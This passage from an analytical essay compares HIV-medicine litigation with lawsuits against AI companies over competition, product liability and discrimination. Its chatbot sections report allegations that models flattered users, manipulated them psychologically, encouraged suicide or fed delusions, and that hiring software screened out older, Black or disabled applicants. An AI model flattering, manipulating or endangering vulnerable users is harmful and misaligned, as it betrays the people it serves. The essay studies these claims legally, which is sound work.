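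Brazil had won discounts by threatening compulsory licences, and in May 2007 President Lula signed one for efavirenz, another antiretroviral. Under TRIPS a government must normally try to negotiate with the patent owner first, but not in an emergency or when the use is public and non-commercial. Brazil was paying Merck $1.59 a pill, and Merck offered to cut this to $1.10, but Indian generics cost about 45 cents. The licence set a royalty of 1.5%. Brazil imported the Indian version until its state laboratory could produce the drug.

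### Who holds market power in AI

AI companies hold market power of very different kinds, depending on what they sell.

- **Chips.** Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips on which developers train and run large models.
- **Cloud computing.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power. Microsoft and Google also sell AI products that compete with those of their customers.
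- **Models.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete with one another, and with models that anyone can download and run.
- **Distribution.** Google controls the dominant search engine, and Apple decides which assistant is built into the iPhone. A good position here can bring a chatbot millions of users whether or not it is the best one.

A claimant would therefore find it hardest to prove dominance in the market for models. The other markets look more like the HIV drug market, in that a few firms control something that others need.

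### The competition cases of 2025 and 2026

The suit closest to Hazel Tau is about ChatGPT's price. In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a California federal court. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleges that an early agreement let Microsoft control how much computing power OpenAI could get. The subscribers argue that Microsoft restricted that supply, which kept ChatGPT's price high and its quality low while Microsoft built a rival product. They say that in February 2025 ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much as competing services for the same amount of text.

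ChatGPT subscribers suing Microsoft asked for triple damages and for the company to sell or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025). Miller (2026), in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, reported from an April hearing that Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative. US federal law generally lets only direct buyers recover antitrust damages, and they had bought from OpenAI, not from Microsoft.

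In September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts dismissed the antitrust claim but refused Microsoft's request to force the dispute into private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissed claim was the one most likely to change how Microsoft deals with AI developers.

Publishers have fared no better against Google. They object to its AI summaries, which appear above its search results, draw on publishers' articles and give readers less reason to click through. In March 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed two news publishers' claim of *tying*, which means making customers take one product in order to get another. The judge held that the publishers had not shown that Google's search engine and its AI tools were separate products, according to *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (Mealey's,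 2026).

Suits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media then failed too, PYMNTS reported on 1 October in *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). The judge accepted that Google's conduct had hurt publishers but found that federal antitrust law did not cover the harm (Montti, 2026, *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*).

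Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, a rival developer, has done somewhat better. It sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone. In September 2026 it settled with Apple and continued its claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The settlement terms are confidential, and the judge refused to let even OpenAI see them. By contrast, the campaigners in South Africa published a fact sheet on their settlement so that any generic maker could use it.

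### Why excessive pricing fits AI poorly

The ChatGPT subscribers' strongest figure is that rivals were selling a similar service for a hundredth of the price. If that is right, ChatGPT's price looks high, but the subscribers could have switched to those rivals. In South Africa, a cheap generic showed what lamivudine ought to cost, but a patent stopped patients from legally buying it, so the price gap was evidence of market power. When customers can download a cheaper model or subscribe to another chatbot, the same gap may show only that people prefer ChatGPT.

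Whether an excessive pricing claim is possible also depends on the country. US federal antitrust law does not prohibit excessive pricing. A monopolist may charge what it likes if it did not win or keep its monopoly by shutting out competitors. The European Union prohibits unfair prices by dominant firms, and South Africa's law still contains section 8(a), so a claimant could at least bring a case in either jurisdiction.

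In an excessive-pricing case against an AI developer, the cost of the product would be hard to calculate. Lamivudine tablets stayed the same from year to year, and a generic maker's price gave a good idea of what they cost to produce. AI developers replace their models every few months, and most of their expense lies in research, training and computing equipment that many products share, so a regulator would have to decide how much of it to attribute to each user. Many people also use chatbots for free.

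A price claim would be more promising if only one company had a model good enough for some essential task, such as diagnosing patients in hospitals that had come to depend on it. Nothing in the present cases shows that any company is in that position.

### Access to chips, data and platforms

The Commission's other two findings against GSK and Boehringer apply better to AI. They concerned the companies' refusal to let competitors use something those competitors needed, and a small AI developer may similarly need chips, cloud capacity, search data or a place on people's phones.

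American courts are reluctant to make a company deal with its rivals. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the essential-facility doctrine and allows claims over a refusal to deal only in narrow circumstances. Lower courts that apply the doctrine ask whether a monopolist controls the facility, whether a competitor could reasonably duplicate it, and whether sharing is feasible. European courts traditionally required the facility to be indispensable. In a 2025 case about Google's software for cars, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed that condition for platforms built for other companies to use.

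The best American precedent came from a government case against Google. A federal judge found in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, potentially including AI companies, and barred exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot. Google appealed. The order resembles the Hazel Tau licences because it requires a dominant firm to share an asset, rather than setting the asset's price.

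An AI model would be harder to share than a drug. A patent publishes the invention, so Cipla needed only GSK's permission to make the drugs, not its help. A developer keeps its model as a secret file, which a competitor would not get through a compulsory licence over the developer's patents. A judge would have to order the developer to hand over the file or provide access to the model through its own servers.

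A developer could also reasonably refuse access on safety grounds, arguing that the model would help someone carry out cyberattacks, and a judge would find it hard to tell whether this was the real reason. GSK's licensees had to register their products with the Medicines Control Council, but no comparable regulator approves the companies that might receive a powerful model.

Wider access would do little for the parents suing over a child's death, or for the nonprofits that want a freeze on new models. Competition law could even hinder the nonprofits. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow their development together. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports the users' argument that this agreement illegally restrained competition.

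A court-ordered freeze would not be an agreement between competitors in the same sense, but a joint settlement with the nonprofits might raise the same objection. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), suggesting that the companies wanted to protect their lead from newcomers.

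## Product liability: from HIV drugs to chatbots

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. It did little to widen access to HIV medicines, because people who went without treatment had taken no drug that could injure them, and a claim over side effects does not challenge a drug's price. The best-known HIV settlement in this field was over infection rather than access to treatment. In 1997 four makers of blood-clotting medicines agreed to pay about $100,000 to each American with haemophilia who had caught the virus from their products.

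Private claimants against AI developers rely on product liability far more than HIV campaigners did. Most of their suits are in California, where the leading ruling on how far a manufacturer's duty extends now concerns an HIV drug.

### The safer drug that came late

The Californian company Gilead Sciences has sold the antiretroviral tenofovir since 2001. The basic form of the drug does not work by mouth, so Gilead developed versions that do. The first, TDF, can harm the kidneys and bones. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in October 2001, Gilead was already studying a second version, TAF, which needed a much lower dose. In an early trial, the company gave TAF to 20 people and TDF to 10 for two weeks. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, restarted in 2010 and won approval in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF ran out.

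About 24,000 patients sued Gilead over kidney, bone and tooth injuries. They allege that the company knew TAF was safer but shelved it to protect its sales of TDF, planning to launch it just before generic copies of TDF arrived. They say TAF could have been on sale by 2006. Gilead replies that the trial showed no meaningful improvement, and that it had expected a truly better drug to bring in an extra $1 billion.

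The patients relied on a general rule in California's Civil Code that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others. They did not claim that TDF was defective, which would have been hard to argue because TDF has saved a great many lives, is still on sale, and suits some patients better than TAF. An appeal court accepted the reasonable-care argument in January 2024, but on 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled against the patients, six votes to one, in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026).

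Five of the six judges who ruled against them seriously doubted that a manufacturer can ever be liable for a product without a defect, but left the question open. They assumed that a wider duty might exist and asked whether drug development should be an exception to it.

The judges' first reason for making an exception was that Gilead could not have known enough to foresee the injuries. The FDA estimates that only about a third of drugs in mid-stage trials move on to large ones, and that 25 to 30% of those go further. Even if Gilead had continued development, the judges reasoned, the large trials might have failed, the FDA might have refused approval, or a patient's doctor might have preferred the old drug.

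Their second reason was the effect on research. A company might feel forced to finish testing every backup drug with a promising early result. Gilead put the cost of doing so for TAF at about $100 million. Money might then go to small improvements instead of diseases with no treatment. Or the company might avoid testing backups, because an early result could become evidence against it.

Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero agreed that the patients should lose, but for a simpler reason. In her view, a claim against a manufacturer over its product always requires a defect, and the patients had conceded that there was none.

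Justice Kelli Evans dissented, arguing that what Gilead knew was a question of fact that the majority had answered without a trial. Even under a duty of care, Gilead could have won by showing a jury that it had a good reason to pause. Evans also rejected the idea that companies already have enough incentive to release safer drugs. Gilead controlled both versions of tenofovir, so patients who needed it could not go to a competitor. Gilead earned $101.8 billion from tenofovir drugs between 2001 and 2021, and it had estimated in its own documents that getting TAF approved would cost another $82 million.

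Evans has the better argument about incentives, because a monopolist gains little from a new product that mostly replaces its old one. But the majority is more persuasive about knowledge, since two weeks of data on 20 people could hardly establish how a drug affects kidneys and bones over years of use.

### How courts decide that a product is defective

A product can be defective because of a mistake in manufacturing, a flaw in the design, or a missing warning. The chatbot suits are about design and warnings. A *design defect* makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when the company builds it as planned. California has two tests for a design defect, and a claimant needs to succeed on only one.

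Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The *risk-utility test*, which California judges call risk-benefit, weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost by the change.

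Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, a few of whom talk to it for hours about wanting to die. Its maker could add a feature that interrupts such conversations and connects the user to a crisis line. The feature would cost $5 million a year to run and wrongly interrupt 200,000 harmless conversations. Each wrong interruption annoys the user, which counts as $10 of harm, and each serious injury counts as $2 million.

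| | The feature prevents 15 injuries a year | The feature prevents 2 injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $30 million | $4 million |
| Running cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Wrong interruptions | $2 million | $2 million |
| The design without the feature | Probably defective | Probably not defective |

Juries do not calculate this precisely, but the example shows that the result depends on how many injuries the feature prevents, and the developer has most of the data on that. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody knows whether the number of injuries prevented is 2 or 15, the manufacturer may therefore lose.

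Under the consumer-expectation test, the claimant would need none of these figures. Their lawyer would ask the jury whether people expect a chatbot to encourage self-harm. But California's courts apply this test only to products whose basic safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience, and a developer would argue that chatbots are too new and complicated for that.

*Failure to warn* is a producer's liability for not telling users about a danger it knew or should have known about. A warning can be inadequate even if the design is sound. The claimant must also show that a proper warning would have changed what happened, for example that parents would have taken the app away.

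Those claims can rest on *strict liability*, which does not require the claimant to show carelessness. In a *negligence* claim, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and caused the injury as a result. In either kind of claim, the defendant's product or conduct must have been a *substantial factor* in the harm, but not necessarily the only one.

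### If an AI developer holds back a safer model

The Gilead ruling binds the San Francisco judge who is handling the suits over ChatGPT. A developer might sell one model while holding back another that is much less likely to encourage self-harm. A user who accepts that the first model is not defective, and complains only that the second came too late, would be unlikely to win in California.

The ruling has limits, which Gibson Dunn, the law firm that acted for several manufacturers' groups supporting Gilead, discusses in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*. The judges did not squarely decide what happens when the safer alternative has already done well in large trials or been approved, and they left open whether the rule applies outside the drug industry. Gibson Dunn thinks claimants would struggle anyway, because the worry about juries second-guessing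 research decisions applies however far testing has gone.

An AI developer could easily fall into the first gap. It can run two finished models on the same test conversations within days, then move users to the safer one from its own servers without needing a regulator to approve it or a doctor to choose it. The developer therefore lacks much of the uncertainty that protected Gilead. It could still argue that test conversations poorly predict real ones, or that the model that is safer for depressed teenagers makes worse mistakes elsewhere.

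The judges' fears about research apply to AI almost unchanged. A cautious lawyer may advise a company not to compare two models if the comparison can become evidence in court. The judges raised a similar concern about carmakers, which might face claims for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner on cars that were already reasonably safe. Evans's argument about monopoly is weaker for chatbots than for tenofovir, because an unhappy user can switch to another company's product.

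Most people suing AI developers do not need this theory, because they claim that the chatbot they used was defective. They can use a safer model the company already had as evidence that a better design was feasible. The California Supreme Court expressly left drug patients free to use alternative designs as evidence in this way. Chatbot users may even have an advantage over drug patients, who must prove negligence because California has exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design since 1988. Chatbots have no such exemption.

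The ChatGPT suits also complain of early release rather than delay. In November 2025 six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven suits over GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released the model too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered users and manipulated them psychologically (Fortune, 2025). Because this complaint concerns the product people actually used, the Gilead ruling does not block it.

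### Garcia v Character Technologies

These claims work only if a chatbot counts as a product. The first important ruling on that question came from Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. The company's app lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations on the app. The suit also named the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

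On 21 May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where it was about ideas the characters expressed. The company's argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech did not end the case at that stage. She also let claims continue against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

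The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply. An age check is clearly part of the design. A sentence that makes a lonely teenager feel that only the chatbot understands them is an idea, but it also results from the design, because a system trained to sound warm will produce such sentences. Garcia could base an argument on either classification.

A jury was due to hear the case in November 2026, but in January the company and Google agreed to settle it, along with suits by families in other states, on confidential terms. No appeal court had reviewed the ruling, so the case set no precedent.

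### Raine v OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. The title page of Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* shows that they are suing both for their own loss and as successors to the claims Adam would have had. Their claims are for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parents allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. Under the risk-utility test, this is an argument that a safer design was available.

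OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had misused the product. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also said that Adam had been at risk before he began using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The misuse defence is weak if OpenAI could foresee the misuse, because both of California's tests for design defects take account of foreseeable use. OpenAI's own figures suggest that it could. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had claimed more than 700 million weekly users that August, so 0.15% is over a million people a week.

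The defence that Adam was already at risk is stronger. It does not excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, but his parents have to persuade a jury that it was. OpenAI can present ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help as a safeguard that worked as intended, while the parents can argue that the system detected the danger a hundred times and still continued the conversation.

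Causation is easier to investigate here than it was in the Gilead case because the conversations are on record. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Habib believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer, but jurors who read those sessions could still disagree about how they affected him.

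On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy brought the Raines' case together with 11 others. The 12 cases came from four Californian counties. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) gives the reason: the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the state's Judicial Council then ordered the coordination in San Francisco. The claimants who asked for it say that they all object to the same features of ChatGPT:

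- a memory that stores intimate details about the user;
- mannerisms that imitate human empathy;
- *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user;
- replies that keep the conversation going;
- availability at any hour, which lets the chatbot take the place of other people.

OpenAI supported putting all the cases before one judge, and Matthew Raine opposed it. Having one judge avoids contradictory rulings and saves the claimants' lawyers from repeating the same work, but it delays the cases that are furthest along. Murphy's order halted every case until a trial judge took over, and it barred new motions about evidence or the wording of the complaints in the meantime. The order made OpenAI's earlier request for a halt unnecessary.

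The group has since almost tripled, to 33 suits. According to KQED, the families were still waiting at the start of December 2026 to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Any trial judge who reaches that question will have two opposing rulings to consider, Conway's and a well-known Californian one about social media.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Adams's heirs were suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at Adams. Their lawsuit is one of the coordinated cases.

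Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. The defendants asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss that suit because of the one in state court, and on 13 April 2026 he refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He also declined to pause it, since the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

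Lawsuits over mass shootings raise the same problem for larger numbers of victims. The law does not normally require people to protect strangers from a third person's crime. California's best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which its Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In the Gilead case, Guerrero described this duty as limited to people who have a special relationship with either the victim or the person who poses the danger. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users, but the claimants' description of ChatGPT as a substitute therapist seems designed to suggest that it does.

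A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It says that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The first of those arguments is harder to make about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that the first seven suits accused OpenAI of negligence for not telling the authorities and of supplying a dangerously defective product. OpenAI has moved to dismiss these suits too. Its knowledge helps the claimants show that the harm was foreseeable,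 but they still have to establish that the company had a duty to report.

A court would have reason to hesitate before creating such a duty. To be safe, a company would report many people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and their private conversations would end up with the police.

The product claims avoid this difficulty because a manufacturer's liability for a defect extends to bystanders. A pedestrian hit by a car because its brakes were defective can sue the carmaker without having any relationship with it. If ChatGPT is a product, and a defect in its design helped to cause an attack, the victims would not have to show that OpenAI should have called the police. They would still have to prove causation, and OpenAI would argue that the attacker's decision broke the causal chain. Courts usually reject that argument if the crime was a foreseeable result of the defect.

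*Merrill v. Navegar* is a discouraging precedent. After a gunman killed eight people in San Francisco in 1993, survivors and relatives sued the maker of two of his guns and lost in the California Supreme Court in 2001. The judges in the Gilead case cited that decision for the rule that a claimant must prove a defect. The 2001 decision rested partly on a state law, since repealed, that protected gunmakers from claims that a gun's risks outweighed its benefits.

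### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot caused a death, but one has decided a similar claim about social media. Thousands of young users, families and school districts are suing the platforms over harm to mental health. California's state courts coordinate their share of these cases, as they do with the ChatGPT suits. According to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the first state *bellwether trial*, a test trial meant to guide the settlement of similar cases, was due to begin before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles on 27 January 2026.

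Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not "products", because product liability law developed around tangible goods and suited platforms badly. The strict liability claims failed, but Kuhl let the claimants argue that the companies had been negligent in designing and running their services. The federal judge overseeing the parallel cases instead considered each feature separately and treated some, such as parental controls, as products.

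The claimant, known in court as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70%, and a further $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies disputed the verdict.

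Two parts of the case should encourage the families suing OpenAI. The jurors found that the apps were a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s problems, even though the defence blamed her home life, much as OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier difficulties. They also accepted that a company can be careless in designing features such as endless scrolling. Kuhl had told them not to blame the platforms for what other people posted, but the company's own system writes a chatbot's replies.

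One jury's verdict is weak evidence, though, and it could be overturned on appeal. K.G.M. could testify about years of compulsive use, while the families of people who died have to reconstruct a state of mind from messages. Meta's $4.2 million share is trivial for a company of its size and would matter only if many later claimants won as much. Two thousand verdicts of $6 million would total $12 billion.

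Kuhl's approach could both help and hurt OpenAI. If ChatGPT is not a product, the families lose strict liability, which makes the manufacturer justify its design, and bystanders lose an easy route to sue. But the Gilead judges linked the need for a defect to claims against manufacturers over their products, so a company that denies selling a product cannot easily insist that claimants prove a product defect. The ordinary duty of reasonable care might then apply to OpenAI in full, and it would have to ask for its own exception, as Gilead did.

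### The European Union's new rules

In Europe, legislation has settled much of what American judges still dispute. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 version, names software as a product and covers AI systems. National laws based on it are to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on the market stay under the previous rules unless the company substantially modifies them.

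Liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, the needs of the group it is meant for, and its ability to keep learning after sale. A company can be liable for harm caused by a later update, or by its failure to supply a necessary one. If a firm builds another developer's model into its own app, that developer can be liable as the maker of a component. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

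The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways.

1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. The court must presume a defect if the company does not disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once there is a defect, the court also presumes causation where the harm is of a kind that the defect typically produces.
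3. If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The first rule matters most for AI, because claimants in many European countries have had no equivalent of American *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Parents could seek a disclosure order for a developer's internal safety tests, and if the developer refused, that would count against it.

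Third-party victims are also in a stronger position than in the United States, since a company remains fully liable even if someone else's act contributed to the harm. Its liability can be reduced if the injured person was at fault, so OpenAI could repeat its misuse argument.

The directive leaves one of the hardest American questions unanswered. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the new directive would cover the software but not the information it produced. European judges may therefore have to distinguish, as Conway did, between an app's design and the ideas it expresses.

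A producer can also still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. An AI developer would have trouble using it for sycophancy or emotional dependence, because researchers and journalists have now described both in detail. It would be more useful against claims over a kind of harm that nobody had seen before.

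## Discrimination law: from HIV status to hiring software

An AI system can also harm people by turning them down for a job, a flat or a loan, and discrimination law deals with that kind of harm. People with HIV used it successfully against an airline, a dentist and an immigration service, and job applicants are now using it against a company that makes hiring software. Much discrimination law consists of ordinary statutes that bind private companies, so claimants avoid the main weakness of constitutional claims over health care.

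### A job, a filling and a residence permit

Jacques Hoffmann applied to South African Airways (SAA) in 1996 to become a cabin attendant. The airline picked him and 11 others from 173 applicants, and its medical examination found him fit. Then a blood test showed that he had HIV, and the airline changed his medical report to "unsuitable".

South African Airways (SAA) argued that people with HIV could not safely have the yellow fever vaccine, might pass other infections to passengers, and would die too soon to repay the cost of training. The medical evidence in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Hoffmann v South African Airways* (2000) contradicted this. Vaccination becomes ineffective only when a patient's count of certain white blood cells drops below 350 per microlitre, and Hoffmann's was 469. SAA also did not test the cabin attendants it already employed.

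On appeal, SAA admitted that it had treated Hoffmann unfairly. The judges held that excluding everyone with HIV was unfair discrimination, because the airline's reasons were true of only some of them. They ordered the airline to offer him the job. The constitution bound SAA because the state owned it. Private employers came under a separate statute, in force since August 1999, that bans discrimination over HIV status and restricts testing.

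In the United States, people disputed whether disability law covered HIV before symptoms appeared. Sidney Abbott had HIV but no serious symptoms when she visited Randon Bragdon, a dentist in Maine, in 1994. He would fill her cavity only in a hospital, where she would have had to pay for the facilities. The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to private dentists, but it protects only people with a disability, which usually means an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity.

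In the US Supreme Court's *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), five of the nine justices held that HIV is an impairment from the moment of infection. They reasoned that it limited the ability of the patient, Abbott, to have children because she risked infecting a partner or a baby. A dentist could still refuse a patient who posed a direct threat to others but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Americans with Disabilities Act*, would need a credible scientific basis for departing from the views of public health authorities. Lower courts had already read an older disability law the same way, so the ruling mainly secured their view nationwide.

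In the third case, Russia refused a residence permit to Viktor Kiyutin, an Uzbek citizen with a Russian wife and daughter, because he could not produce a certificate showing that he was free of HIV. In *Kiyutin v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that people with HIV are a vulnerable group with a history of prejudice, so a government needs especially strong reasons to single them out. Russia lacked such reasons. It admitted tourists without a test, and it gave foreign residents free treatment only in emergencies, so they were unlikely to strain its budget.

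Armenia lifted its restrictions four months after the judgment, and Moldova did so in 2012. Russia insisted that its law needed no change. Its judges began to rule for many applicants with family there, but in 2015 its Constitutional Court had to tell the legislature to amend the law.

None of these cases made a medicine cheaper, but one described in Ezer and Patel's *Strategic Litigation to Advance Public Health* did lead to treatment. In *Attorney General v. Tapela*, Botswana's Court of Appeal struck down a policy of denying free HIV drugs to foreign prisoners. The claimants won because the state already gave those drugs to other prisoners. Discrimination law can make the distribution of an existing benefit fairer, but a company that charges every patient $10,000 is not treating any of them differently.

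### Intent and unequal results

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, and the claimant has to prove that this was the reason. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without good justification, and the claimant does not have to prove intent. European law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called *indirect discrimination*.

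The HIV claimants could easily prove why they were treated differently, because SAA, Bragdon and the Russian government all openly gave HIV as the reason. A hiring system is unlikely to contain a rule that mentions race or age, but it can still infer them from other facts. Derek Mobley's CV, for example, shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which reveals his sex and suggests his race and approximate age. Most claims over AI therefore depend on disparate impact.

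A claimant must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. In employment cases over race or sex, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. A fire service might justify a strength test this way even if fewer women pass it. The claimant can still win by pointing to an equally good method with a smaller disparity. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

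### The four-fifths comparison

Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a quick way to look for a disparity. Suppose hiring software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and passes 300 of the men and 220 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.73. Because this is below the guidelines' threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8, regulators would generally treat it as evidence that the software disadvantages women.

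The ratio can mislead in both directions, depending on how many people applied:

| Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 0.73 | Yes | Very unlikely |
| 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | Yes | Easily |
| 30,000 of 100,000 (30%) | 27,000 of 100,000 (27%) | 0.90 | No | Practically impossible |

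In the small company, two more successful women would have closed the gap. In the large one, the software meets the four-fifths standard even though 3,000 fewer women than men got through. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well.

Combined figures can also hide a problem. Suppose the software passes 20% of male engineers, 10% of female engineers, and half of all applicants for office jobs. If women apply mainly for office jobs and men mainly for engineering jobs, women can have the higher pass rate overall. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research with a similar finding, that a hiring tool can pass an audit on its overall figures while systematically screening out Black applicants.

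### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour, which suggests nobody read it. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company. Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, also alleges that the personality tests on the platform screen out people with such conditions.

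Workday replied that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. The federal employment laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs in an office.

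Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a supplier designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without the agent theory, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

Her ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), she also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact to proceed. Like any judge at that stage, she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true.

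In *Mobley v. Workday* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025), Lin let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, which people must choose to join, whereas a class action often includes everyone who does not opt out. The Workday action covers applicants aged 40 or over who have used the company's platform since September 2020. Workday objected that the applicants' jobs, qualifications and rejection rates all differed. Lin answered that they had all allegedly competed under the same recommendation system, so the question of whether it disadvantaged older people would have the same answer for all of them. One part of that system, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job posting and grades the match from "strong" to "low".

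Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination were no reason to leave the possible victims uninformed. The claimants had to meet only a low standard of proof at this stage, and Lin's order only let the court notify people who might want to join, which more than 15,000 did.

A June 2026 ruling also mostly favored the claimants. According to Sellers, Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history, to flag applicants. She did dismiss a claim about Asian American applicants, but on procedural grounds.

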